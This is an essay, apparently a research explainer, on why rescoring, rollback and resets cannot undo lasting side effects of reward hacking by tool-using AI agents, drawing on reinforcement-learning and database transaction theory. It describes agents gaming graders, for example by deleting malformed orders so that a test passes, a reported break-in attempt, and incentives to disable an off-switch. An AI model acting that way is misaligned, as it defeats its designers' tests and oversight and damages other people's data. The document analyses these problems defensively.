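# Reward exploits whose side effects regrading cannot undo

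## What regrading and rollback restore, and what they leave changed

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which run code, query databases and operate web browsers as well as producing text.

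An episode, also called a rollout, is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the final score. During an episode, the model makes tool calls, which are written requests, such as a command or a database query, that other software carries out. The results come back as text, and the model decides what to do next. The commands usually run in a sandbox, which OpenAI describes in its account of a July 2026 security incident as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The sandbox restricts what code the model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. When the episode ends, a grader, often a short program that runs tests, assigns the score. The training software then compares scores across many episodes and updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

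Graders are imperfect, and a model under training will often find a way to score well that the task's designer did not intend. This is called a reward exploit, or reward hack. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the average reward that a way of behaving earns from the grader, and J₂ the average it would earn from a perfect grader. The grader is hackable if switching from some way of behaving π to another, π′, can raise the score, J₁(π) < J₁(π′), while making the real outcome worse, J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In the paper's example, a household robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, so it scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although its owner cares about all the rooms equally.

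An agent with live tools can delete files, alter records, use up a paid service or send a message to a stranger, and those changes outlast the episode. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theoretical study of agents whose users change their instructions midway, divides an agent's state into two parts. The context is the text the agent has accumulated, which anyone running the agent can always cut back to an earlier point. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of those changes can be undone.

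### The designer's advantage

A designer who discovers weeks later that an agent cheated in training can still rescore every logged episode that used the exploit, train the behaviour away, or discard the affected weights and resume from an older copy. These options exist because the designer owns the episode log, the grader that gave the mistaken reward and the weights trained on it, whereas a company that loses data to an intruder can change its passwords and patch the hole but cannot erase the intruder's copies. On this view, a grader does not need to be right immediately, so long as somebody keeps the logs and eventually works out the truth.

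Ajeya Cotra's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, lists late correction among the ordinary measures a developer would take. The developer would look for bad behaviour that had initially earned a positive reward and change that reward to a large negative one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay that likens training to a legal system, points out that designers, unlike courts, have total control over the incentives. They can also keep an archive of past hacks for the grader to consult, while the agent carries over only its weights from one episode to the next. The essay adds that designers can always revise old rewards in light of new information, much as a later judgment overturns a precedent. Such reviews are feasible at scale, as OpenAI re-examined millions of past rollouts after its July 2026 incident.

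There is also some evidence that correction works. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker judges the answers. It reports that auditing some of the responses and feeding the audited labels back into training reduced the hacks and raised the share of correct answers. This result is for contextual bandits, problems in which the agent makes a single choice, receives a reward, and can't affect the next problem. It is good evidence about scores and weights, but not about lasting side effects, because contextual bandits have none.

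Cotra doubted that late penalties would make a model honest, because a capable model might learn to avoid only the cheating its overseers catch. This concern is about what the model learns, so it would apply even to an agent with no access to the outside world. For side effects, the essay's more important assumption is that the agent has no internet connection in the laboratory and works with downloaded copies of web pages. In the same scenario, copies of the agent go online after deployment, and the company continues to train on their performance. The company still owns the logs, the grader and the weights, but the agent can now change things the company doesn't own.

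The designer's advantage therefore covers the reward channel, the path from transcript to grader to score to weight update by which an episode is meant to have its effects. If an exploit has consequences only along that path, correcting it late may be nearly as good as preventing it. Late correction does not restore a deleted customer file, because the deletion happened outside that path.

### Three separate operations

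"Undoing" an exploit can mean three different operations, and they act on different things.

Regrading means rescoring the logged episodes with a corrected grader and using the new scores in training. Checkpoint rollback means returning to a copy of the weights saved before the model learned the exploit. Environment reset means putting the files, databases and running programs that the agent acted on back into a known starting state.

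| Operation | Logged scores | Model weights | Designer's own systems | Other people's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading | Yes, if the log shows what happened | Only through further training | No | No |
| Checkpoint rollback | No | Yes, at the price of all later learning | No | No |
| Environment reset | No | No | Yes, as far as the saved copy reaches | No |

Regrading, rollback and resetting the environment usually fall short when used alone. Rolling back the weights without correcting the grader removes the learned exploit, but further training rewards the model for finding it again. Resetting the files without the other two lets a model that has already learned to cheat do so again. Regrading alone corrects the episodes where somebody recognised the exploit, but what the model learned may have spread further. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a large model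 trained on many environments with exploitable graders. The model learned to hack them, and its behaviour changed beyond the hacks it had practised. That is an argument for going back to older weights when the exploit was widespread.

Environment reset is the only operation in the table that acts on the world, but it has limits, including the time it takes. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate cloud-hosted Android phones. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, too long to repeat after every episode, so their system only returns to the home screen and lets changes to files and the clipboard persist.

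The more serious limit is that a local rollback cannot undo changes made elsewhere. Beechey and colleagues observe that a social media post is not stored on the phone, so no local operation will remove it. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for recovering interrupted agent training. The system's guarantee covers the sandbox's own files and running programs, but explicitly excludes writable remote services and storage that the sandbox shares with its host machine. The owner of a remote service may have a backup, but the designer can use it only if the owner agrees.

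### Eight episodes and one database

Suppose a test database holds customer orders in eight batches, each including a few orders with malformed dates. The agent's task is to repair an import program that crashes on such dates. Eight episodes run one after another on this database, and the test in each episode feeds the program a different batch. The agent fails the test in four episodes. In another, it repairs the program and passes. In the other three, it deletes the malformed orders from its batch, so the broken program runs without crashing and the test passes.

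Many training methods compare an episode's score with those of others in its group. *BIRD-RL* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), to train database agents. In the simplest version, an episode's advantage is its score minus the group mean. A positive advantage makes the actions in that episode more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the group's mean is 4/8, or 0.5, so every pass has an advantage of +0.5 and every failure −0.5. An episode that passes by deleting the orders therefore gets the same advantage as one that passes by repairing the program, and deletion happens three times as often.

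Now the designer notices the deletions and regrades. The three false passes become zeros, so the mean reward falls to 1/8, or 0.125. The honest pass then has an advantage of 0.875, while the three deletions and four honest failures each have −0.125. (Common versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, in which case regrading raises the honest pass's advantage from 1 to about 2.65.) If the designer prefers Cotra's large negative reward and scores each deletion at −1, the mean becomes −0.25. The honest pass then has an advantage of 1.25 and each deletion −0.75. Each honest failure gets +0.25, so training mildly encourages attempts that achieved nothing. This is odd but probably tolerable, because failing honestly is better than deleting the orders.

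Delay weakens the correction because GRPO multiplies each advantage by the current model's probability of producing the episode, divided by the probability under the model that did produce it. If the model has learned to delete in the intervening weeks and is now a tenth as likely to write the honest repair, the regraded advantage of 0.875 counts for only 0.0875. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* describes a general trade-off between accuracy and staleness, in which a later verdict is better informed but applies to a model that has since changed. Returning to the checkpoint that produced the episode brings the ratio back to 1, which is a good reason to combine regrading with rollback.

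The scores are now in order, or nearly so, and the deleted orders are still missing.

Suppose the next eight episodes use the same eight batches. Three of the batches no longer contain a malformed order, so the broken program passes on them before the agent acts, and even a pointless edit scores 1. If one agent repairs the program in the other five episodes and four fail, the mean is again 0.5, and so is the honest repair's advantage, the same figure that the regrading had corrected. The corrected grader misses this because it searches each episode's log for deletions, and the deletions happened in earlier episodes. An investigator could find the cause by tracing each batch's history across episodes, but not by rescoring episodes one at a time.

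Rollback doesn't help here either. A model restored to its state before the exploit would resume training on the depleted database, and would learn from three out of eight batches that any edit is acceptable.

Side effects can corrupt the evidence that regrading relies on. A log records what the agent wrote and saw, but its meaning depends on the state of the systems at the time. *Belayer* includes that state in its definition of a recoverable episode. After action k, the record is Pₖ = (Lₖ, Fₖ, Rₖ), where Lₖ is the log, Fₖ the state of the file system and Rₖ the state of the running programs. A designer who kept only Lₖ has a transcript of work on a database that no longer exists. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, provided that the state it reads captures the effects. A grader that reads only the log does not meet that condition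 whenever the effects came from another episode.

The problem also occurs outside invented databases. Qu and colleagues warn that a reused copy of a database may carry changes left by earlier rollouts, which contaminate the feedback and destabilise training. To prevent this, they tie each episode to its own copy, mark any copy that an agent has modified, and reset it before another episode can use it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes reward hacks across a large collection of training environments, lists graders that rely on mutable state as a subtler problem related to leaked answers. Beechey and colleagues welcome leftover changes on their phones as realistic noise, but they still schedule periodic hard resets because a finite set of tasks would become trivial as the phones filled up with finished work.

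*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests long-term memory in agents that work through linked episodes on a simulated database. In early runs, some agents processed refunds in an episode where the user had explicitly told them to wait. Later episodes, meant to test whether the agents remembered the details, then passed because the refund was already in the database. The fix was to count an episode as a success only if its check changed from false to true during that episode. Of 9,940 episodes, 22 began with the check already satisfied, and all 22 were scored as failures.

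Twenty-two is a small number, but the linked chains were only four to six episodes long, and leftovers have much more time to build up in a training run that never resets its database. The same rule would correct the scores in the orders example by turning the three empty passes into zeros, which would return the mean to 0.125. The rule has two drawbacks. Somebody must run the test at the start of every episode, which means inspecting the database as well as the log. And an agent that repaired the program properly would still score zero if it happened to draw a depleted batch.

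### Which effects, and on what

David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the *Social Impact* section of their AI textbook, use a delivery robot to distinguish side effects from reward hacking. Spilling coffee on the carpet because the robot is in a hurry is a side effect, while throwing all the mail in the rubbish so that none is left undelivered is reward hacking. With live tools, one action can be both the exploit and the damage, as throwing away the mail would be. Deleting the malformed orders is another example, because the deletion itself earned the score.

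Other changes are incidental. An agent may fill a shared disk with temporary copies while working on an honest solution or, as in one case OpenAI reports, leave a file on a shared server during a failed break-in attempt. Regrading discourages the actions that earned a false score, but an incidental change may have earned nothing, and regrading can even strengthen the encouragement for it. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole episode and assigns it equally to every token, the small units of text in which a model writes, as Beechey and colleagues point out in explaining why they chose a different method. If the agent that honestly repaired the import program also filled the disk, then regrading raised the encouragement for both actions from 0.5 to 0.875.

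How much can be restored also depends on whether the data was deleted or altered. Deleted data is often the easiest to restore, because its absence is noticeable and a backup may exist. Altered data can be harder because nothing looks missing. By the time somebody finds the wrong value, other programs may have read it and acted on it, so restoring the old value repairs only one of many affected records.

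Regrading and rollback do not restore the resources an agent has consumed. Zhai and colleagues treat tokens and elapsed time as unrecoverable and leave them out of their model of rollback. A designer can buy more computing time or wait for a usage quota to refill, but someone who could not use the service for an afternoon does not get that time back. Paying them compensation would offset the loss but not reverse it.

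Rollback helps least when an agent discloses private information. If an agent sends a private file to an outside website, the designer's own copy is undamaged, and resetting the sandbox doesn't remove the copy on the website. A designer can make a leaked password useless by changing it, because systems then stop accepting the old one. Source code, medical records and private messages can't be replaced this way. A designer whose agent has published them has better logs than a hacked company would, but is equally unable to take the information back.

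## Theory from reinforcement learning: why trial and error depends on resets

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and most of its theory assumes that an error has no consequences after the episode ends. Most algorithms begin every episode by drawing a starting state from the same distribution, as Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues point out in *Leave no Trace* (2017). With a physical robot, that often means a person has to put things back. A model that only writes text can start over when it is given the prompt again. *Thinking Machines* (2025), on mathematical reasoning in language models, describes the state in such training as the prompt plus every token generated so far, with no outside world that changes in response. An agent with live tools cannot be reset this easily, and many of the proven guarantees do not cover it unless somebody provides a reset.

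Losing resets does harm even where nothing can break. In a simulated task in *Leave no Trace*, the agent has to catch a hanging ball in a cup. An agent trained without resets never learned to catch the ball from below, because once the ball was in the cup, the agent could earn the maximum reward by keeping it there and got no more practice at the harder task of catching it. The larger problem arises when the agent can reach a state it cannot leave.

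### States, traps and reachability

Theorists describe the learner's situation as a Markov decision process. The process starts in a state drawn from a distribution p₀. At each step the world is in some state s from a set S, and the agent chooses an action a from a set A and receives a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. For an agent with live tools, s has to include the world state as well as the transcript.

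Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ = 1, R is the probability of ever arriving under the best policy. If γᵣ is a little below 1, a long way back counts for less than a short one.

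A state s is absorbing if P(s | s, a) = 1 for every action a, so the agent stays there whatever it does. An absorbing state is a trap if the agent could have earned more elsewhere. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap more broadly, as any state that forces a loss proportional to the length of the run. In the earlier orders database example, agents could delete the malformed orders but not recreate them, so the intact database had a reachability of 0 from the depleted one.

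Many proofs rule out traps by assuming that the process is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. A helicopter that can crash violates this assumption, because it cannot fly back to its starting point after a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain that other researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice.

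### What one wrong guess costs

Kosoy's example uses only two actions. The agent starts in state s₁ and earns 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to s₂ and earns 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

Suppose that the two environments are equally likely and the run lasts T steps. Before its first action, the learner has observed nothing that tells them apart, so any rule for choosing that action picks the trap with probability 1/2. A right guess earns T and a wrong one earns nothing, so the expected loss is T/2, half the maximum reward. A similar bound holds without assuming equal odds. A learner that picks a with probability q loses (1 − q)T on average in the first environment and qT in the second. These losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

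If the same run is split into episodes of H steps, with a reset to s₁ after each, a wrong first guess loses only one episode's reward, because the learner can avoid that action afterwards. The expected loss is H/2. With 100 episodes of 50 steps, that is 25 out of an obtainable 5,000, compared with 2,500 without resets.

A cautious learner might refuse both actions and wait, if it has that option, but waiting earns nothing either. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it.

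Some theorists avoid the problem by measuring the agent's losses in each episode against the best it could have done from where that episode began. Kosoy objects, as do Plaut and colleagues, that this definition counts an agent in the trap as doing perfectly well, since every action there is equally bad. Group-relative training such as GRPO has a similar limitation. If eight attempts all start inside the trap and score 0, their mean is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the update contains no sign that anything has gone wrong.

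Unlike the two-action example, reward exploits involve an incorrect reward. The depleted orders database was worse for the designer but easier to score well on. Measured by the score, the trap looks like Heaven, so a learner has a reason to go there.

### Why regrading is not a reset

Write a logged episode as a sequence of states, actions and rewards that ends in a final state:

(s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_H).

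Regrading replaces each reward r with a corrected r′ and leaves every other term unchanged, including the final state s_H. The next episode begins at s_H unless a reset draws a new starting state from p₀. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a reset as an intervention that brings the system to a specified state by means beyond the agent's abilities, and proposes to count resets against the agent alongside lost reward.

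In the example with 5,000 steps and no resets, suppose the learner takes the trap at the first step because a faulty grader rewarded it, and the designer corrects the score after 500 steps. Even if the learner now knows for certain that the action was wrong, it will still earn 0 for the remaining 4,500 steps.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases its approach on this point. It treats writing a reward function as a game with many rounds, in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting the reward immediately is futile, because the better-specified task needs that equipment too.

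Regrading can work when laboratories run many episodes in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. If a trap ruins one copy, the model learns to avoid that trap in the others, and with 100 copies the loss is about 1%. The spare copies serve as resets, but only until all 100 agents can reach the same outside service.

### Staying where return is possible

If nobody can guarantee a reset, the agent might at least avoid going anywhere it cannot come back from. Moldovan and Abbeel turn this into a constraint. The agent holds a belief β, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. An exploring policy πₒ is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

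E_β E[probability that πᵣ reaches s₀ from S_T] ≥ δ,

where s₀ is home and S_T is the state in which πₒ happens to be when somebody recalls the agent at time T. With δ = 0.98, an agent recalled without warning gets home 98% of the time, averaged over its belief.

The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. It isn't enough for each environment to have some route back, because the agent may not know which route to take. If the route is on the left in half of the possible environments and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal, an agent that sets out has only an even chance of getting back.

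Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an exact general method is unlikely to be practical. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it also rules out some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. They scored each run by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain. The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The constrained explorers scored 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Planning at δ = 0.98 took 5.9 seconds per step instead of 1.6.

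So caution helped exploration overall, at least on this terrain, because a stuck rover learns very little. But the method has to start with a belief that gives the real environment a reasonable probability. The rover had satellite height maps to base that belief on, while an agent using an unfamiliar web service has nothing comparable.

*Leave no Trace* replaces the map with experience. The agent learns two policies, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that tries to return to the starting distribution. Before the forward policy acts, the software looks up Q_reset(s, a), an estimate of how well the reset policy would do after action a in state s. It permits the action only if

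Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is roughly the probability that a reset will succeed. When the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails repeatedly, the agent requests a hard reset from outside.

In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the hard resets. On a simulated running robot near a cliff, it used about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and ended with a substantially higher reward.

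These are good results for a laboratory where a technician resets the robots. They are less reassuring about irreversible damage, because the safeguard failed each time a hard reset was still needed. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed rescue. Their method reduces the need for outside resets but still assumes that one is available, and it treats all hard resets as equally bad.

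An agent can also learn about a trap without entering it by asking an advisor. In Kosoy's model, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor who never enters traps and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. If 1/α measures how far ahead the agent plans, the total loss grows no faster than (1/α)^(3/4) and the number of questions grows like (1/α)^(1/4). Ignoring constants, which may be large, a horizon of 10,000 steps would mean a loss on the order of 1,000 and about ten questions.

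The result covers finite lists of possible environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent either asks a mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues still obtains a guarantee for infinitely many states by assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The agent asks only in unfamiliar situations, its rate of asking falls towards zero, and its average reward approaches the mentor's.

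This seems to me the soundest of the remedies in theory, but an agent without resets still needs knowledge that it can't safely acquire by experiment.

### Charging for lost options

A constraint on irreversible actions can be too blunt. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which no agent can make without breaking eggs. They prefer a penalty that a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh:

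r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the belief above), s′ is a baseline state for comparison and d measures how far the actual state deviates from it. Their proposed measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It assigns the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

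Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, compares the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_n. For each, Q_i(s, a) is the most that an agent pursuing R_i could earn after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Q_i(s, ∅).

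The auxiliary rewards can be random, because breaking equipment should interfere with so many goals that even arbitrary ones are affected. AUP also penalises gains in the agent's ability to earn these rewards, so that it can't benefit from disabling its off-switch.

The early tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The 2019 study by Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with a different way to do damage, and the agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards. A planning agent with AUP got the best outcome in all five, compared with three for an agent with relative reachability and two for an agent with no penalty. In the simplest damage test, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

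Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which the reward ignores damage to certain green patterns. They used a single auxiliary reward that a neural network had learned from random exploration. The results were strong for 2020 but uneven across tasks. After five million steps on the one task with random disturbances, AUP had earned 111% of the reward of ordinary training with 39% of the side effects. On another task it left three quarters of the side effects, and on a third task it left 63% and earned less reward than ordinary training.

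When the concern is irreversible exploits during training, the schedule of these experiments matters more than the scores. The gridworld agents explored at random for their first 4,000 of 6,000 episodes. In SafeLife, the penalty was absent for the first 1.1 million of five million steps, while the software learned the values needed to compute it. The 2020 paper acknowledges that AUP can still make serious mistakes during training. AUP is meant to limit the finished policy's side effects, and its designers suggest combining it with safe-exploration methods. That is reasonable, but an agent would still have to learn AUP in a world with resets before entering one without them.

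### How a penalty can go wrong

Relative reachability and AUP both limit side effects by adding a term to the reward, and an agent can exploit that term like any other. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and incurs a penalty at every step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

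Using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

The fix is a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removed both behaviours in the tests, and later work still uses it, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). However, it can miss some side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. The baseline can also miss delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, disabling an off-switch one step early incurs a penalty of 1, although the full effect is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their usual setting of γ = 0.996.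 An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so the comparison shows almost no difference. Simulating several steps ahead fixes this if the agent's model is good enough.

In the orders database, the penalty also shrinks with each deletion. Suppose that each of the eight batches is either intact or depleted and that agents can delete but not restore. The database then has 2⁸ = 256 states, all reachable at the start. The first deletion puts half of them permanently out of reach, so relative reachability with a stepwise baseline and no discounting gives a penalty of 0.5. The second deletion removes half of the remaining states, for a penalty of 0.25, and the third has a penalty of 0.125. By the eighth, the penalty is 1/256. If a false pass gives a reward of 1, then β must exceed 2 to deter the first deletion, 8 to deter the third and 256 to deter the last.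 At β = 256, the first deletion has a penalty of 128, even if it is legitimate, such as erasing a batch at a customer's request.

Either of two changes would solve this problem in this case. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and the 2020 version of AUP, with one auxiliary reward for keeping each batch intact, would penalize every deletion equally. But both require the designer to know in advance that the malformed orders are worth keeping, and a designer who knew that could have written a better test.

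Computing the penalty is also hard. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They say the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds. A database with only 40 yes-or-no fields has about a trillion states. AUP scales better because it needs only a few value estimates, though these must be accurate for actions the agent has rarely tried.

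Finally, a penalty covers only the effects that its designers represent. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that a general metric for side effects is difficult to define. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options. If an agent uses up a stranger's quota on a service the agent will never need again, its own prospects are unchanged and the penalty is zero. Copying a private file to an outside website may also incur no penalty if the world model doesn't represent who has read the file.

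Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding the known bad incentives "a bare minimum" and expect other cases to turn up. Turner and colleagues reply that random auxiliary rewards often catch effects that nobody listed. They add that a designer can begin with a very large λ, at which the agent does almost nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible when the agent's failures are visible, but an agent that exploits its reward appears to become useful at the same setting where it begins to cheat.

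### Language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied harmful tool use by language-model agents at evaluation time. Its experiments study training instead, and they are relevant to the proposal that agents should ask for help. On unfamiliar tasks with an ambiguous contact, none of its model variants learned to ask.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models. Smaller models score each proposed action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and their scores for a safe default action. The software chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. It raises λ after every harmful outcome and lowers it after harmless ones, to bring the rate of harm towards a target the user has chosen.

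One set of tests used text adventures with labels for unethical acts. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, the unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, the method reduced violations to 12.7% and earned about the same reward, 55.5. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by an agent that always took the safest action. On software-repair tasks, the method also kept harmful outcomes near the chosen rates but solved fewer problems than the unconstrained agent.

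The guarantee covers only averages and requires a default action that is always safe. An average is a poor measure for traps because harm that cannot be undone accumulates. A 5% rate over 1,000 actions allows 50 harmful ones, and the damage from all 50 remains if none can be undone. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to rare catastrophes.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the learned resets of *Leave no Trace*. Its software checks each tool call before it runs, looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it and blocks the call if the weakest step in that sequence scores below 0.80. People write the reversibility labels. In simulated customer service, with six models and three kinds of business, the check improved average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations. One small model's reward rose from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, while the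 strongest model's fell from 0.660 to 0.541. Task reward measures completed tasks, so these results don't show how much damage the check prevented.

A check before the action can stop even the first deletion, which a penalty afterward cannot. But the check requires knowing what each tool does, which is feasible for a fixed list of booking functions and much harder for a command line.

Returning to the starting state may not be the right aim when other people are using the same system. Replacing a file with its saved copy can erase a colleague's later work, as Waghmare and Sufi note in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). In the theory, a reset does no such harm because nobody else is in the environment.

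## Theory from databases: which actions can be delayed, reversed or only compensated

Reinforcement learning theory usually models a single agent acting in its environment, but databases have long had many users at once. When Jim Gray wrote *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the largest airlines and banks already had about 10,000 terminals, and a fault halfway through one customer's booking must not corrupt anyone else's. Engineers handle this by grouping changes into transactions, in which either all the changes happen or none do. If a bank's computer breaks down after taking $50 from one account and before adding it to another, the software puts the $50 back.

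Gray compares a transaction to a contract, which binds nobody until the parties sign. A transaction either commits, and its changes become permanent, or aborts, and none of its changes survive. After a commit, the only remedy for an error is another transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. For example, a company that has underpaid someone leaves the original payment in place and makes a second one for the difference.

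### What a log can undo

Software that can abort a transaction usually keeps a log that lists, for each change, the object's name, old value and new value. To abort, it works back through the log and restores the old values. After a crash, it can take an older copy of the database and reapply the new values from every committed transaction. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which he could follow back to undo the walk in but not the killing of the Minotaur.

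An episode's transcript is not a log in this sense. For the orders database, it would contain the agent's deletion command and perhaps the number of rows deleted, but not the orders themselves.

Gray divides actions into three classes. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. A protected action, such as an ordinary database update, is one the software can reverse, and must reverse if the transaction aborts. A real action, such as dispensing cash, is one that nobody can undo. The class depends on the system as well as the action. For example, overwriting a file is protected only if the software saved the old contents.

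Real actions have to wait until the transaction commits. Until then, the software only records the program's request. Each request has an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that a restart after a crash doesn't dispense cash twice.

Transactions must also not read each other's uncommitted changes. If a second transaction reads an uncommitted value, acts on it and commits, the first can no longer abort cleanly. This rule would have protected the orders database if the software had run each episode as a transaction and aborted it after grading, because the deletions would have been undone before the next episode began. A bank could not abort every transaction, but a designer usually needs only the log and the score from a training episode.

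Databases commonly hide uncommitted changes by locking the records, which makes other transactions wait. If two transactions wait for each other, they are deadlocked, and the software has to abort one. Gray reports that deadlocks appear to rise with the fourth power of transaction size, so episodes that touch twice as many records would deadlock about 16 times as often. Transactions in 1981 lasted a second or two, but an agent's episode can last for hours. Giving each episode its own copy of the database is often more practical than locking.

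Releasing the locks early means that undoing a transaction can again erase a colleague's later work. Suppose an account holds $100, one transaction adds $20, and another then withdraws $50, leaving $70. If the first transaction aborts and the software restores the old value of $100, the balance no longer reflects the withdrawal. Subtracting the $20 instead gives the correct balance of $50, because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. The order does matter when two people edit the same paragraph, and Gray says that nobody knew how far the method would generalise.

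Undoing a value is harder still if other programs have already used it. Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork to record which transactions depended on which values, so that a correction could spread to every dependent transaction. Graham Wood later showed that these records grow exponentially.

### Sagas

Logs and locks work only on systems the software controls. Gray's example is a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but for the airline the flight booking is complete. The travel agent can't abort it and needs a further transaction to cancel it. Gray suggests the software should note a compensating transaction for each step as it completes. If all else fails, this can be a message to a human: "Help, I can't handle this".

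Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for long tasks of this kind. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, define it formally. A saga is a series of transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Every step Tᵢ except the last has a compensating transaction CTᵢ. If the saga aborts after step k, the full sequence of events is

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, CTₖ, …, CT₂, CT₁.

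The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that changes a setting from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2 must undo the second change first to get back to 0. If it started with the first change, it would restore 0 and then 1, leaving the setting at 1.

The last step needs no compensation, because the saga is complete once that step commits. A sequential saga can therefore include only one step that cannot be compensated, and that step must come last, after everything that might fail.

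Compensation is weaker than reversal. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham write that a compensating transaction undoes a step's effects semantically but need not restore the earlier state. Other people can see each step as soon as it commits. If the travel agent books the last seat on a flight and cancels an hour later, someone who wanted that seat may already have bought a ticket elsewhere.

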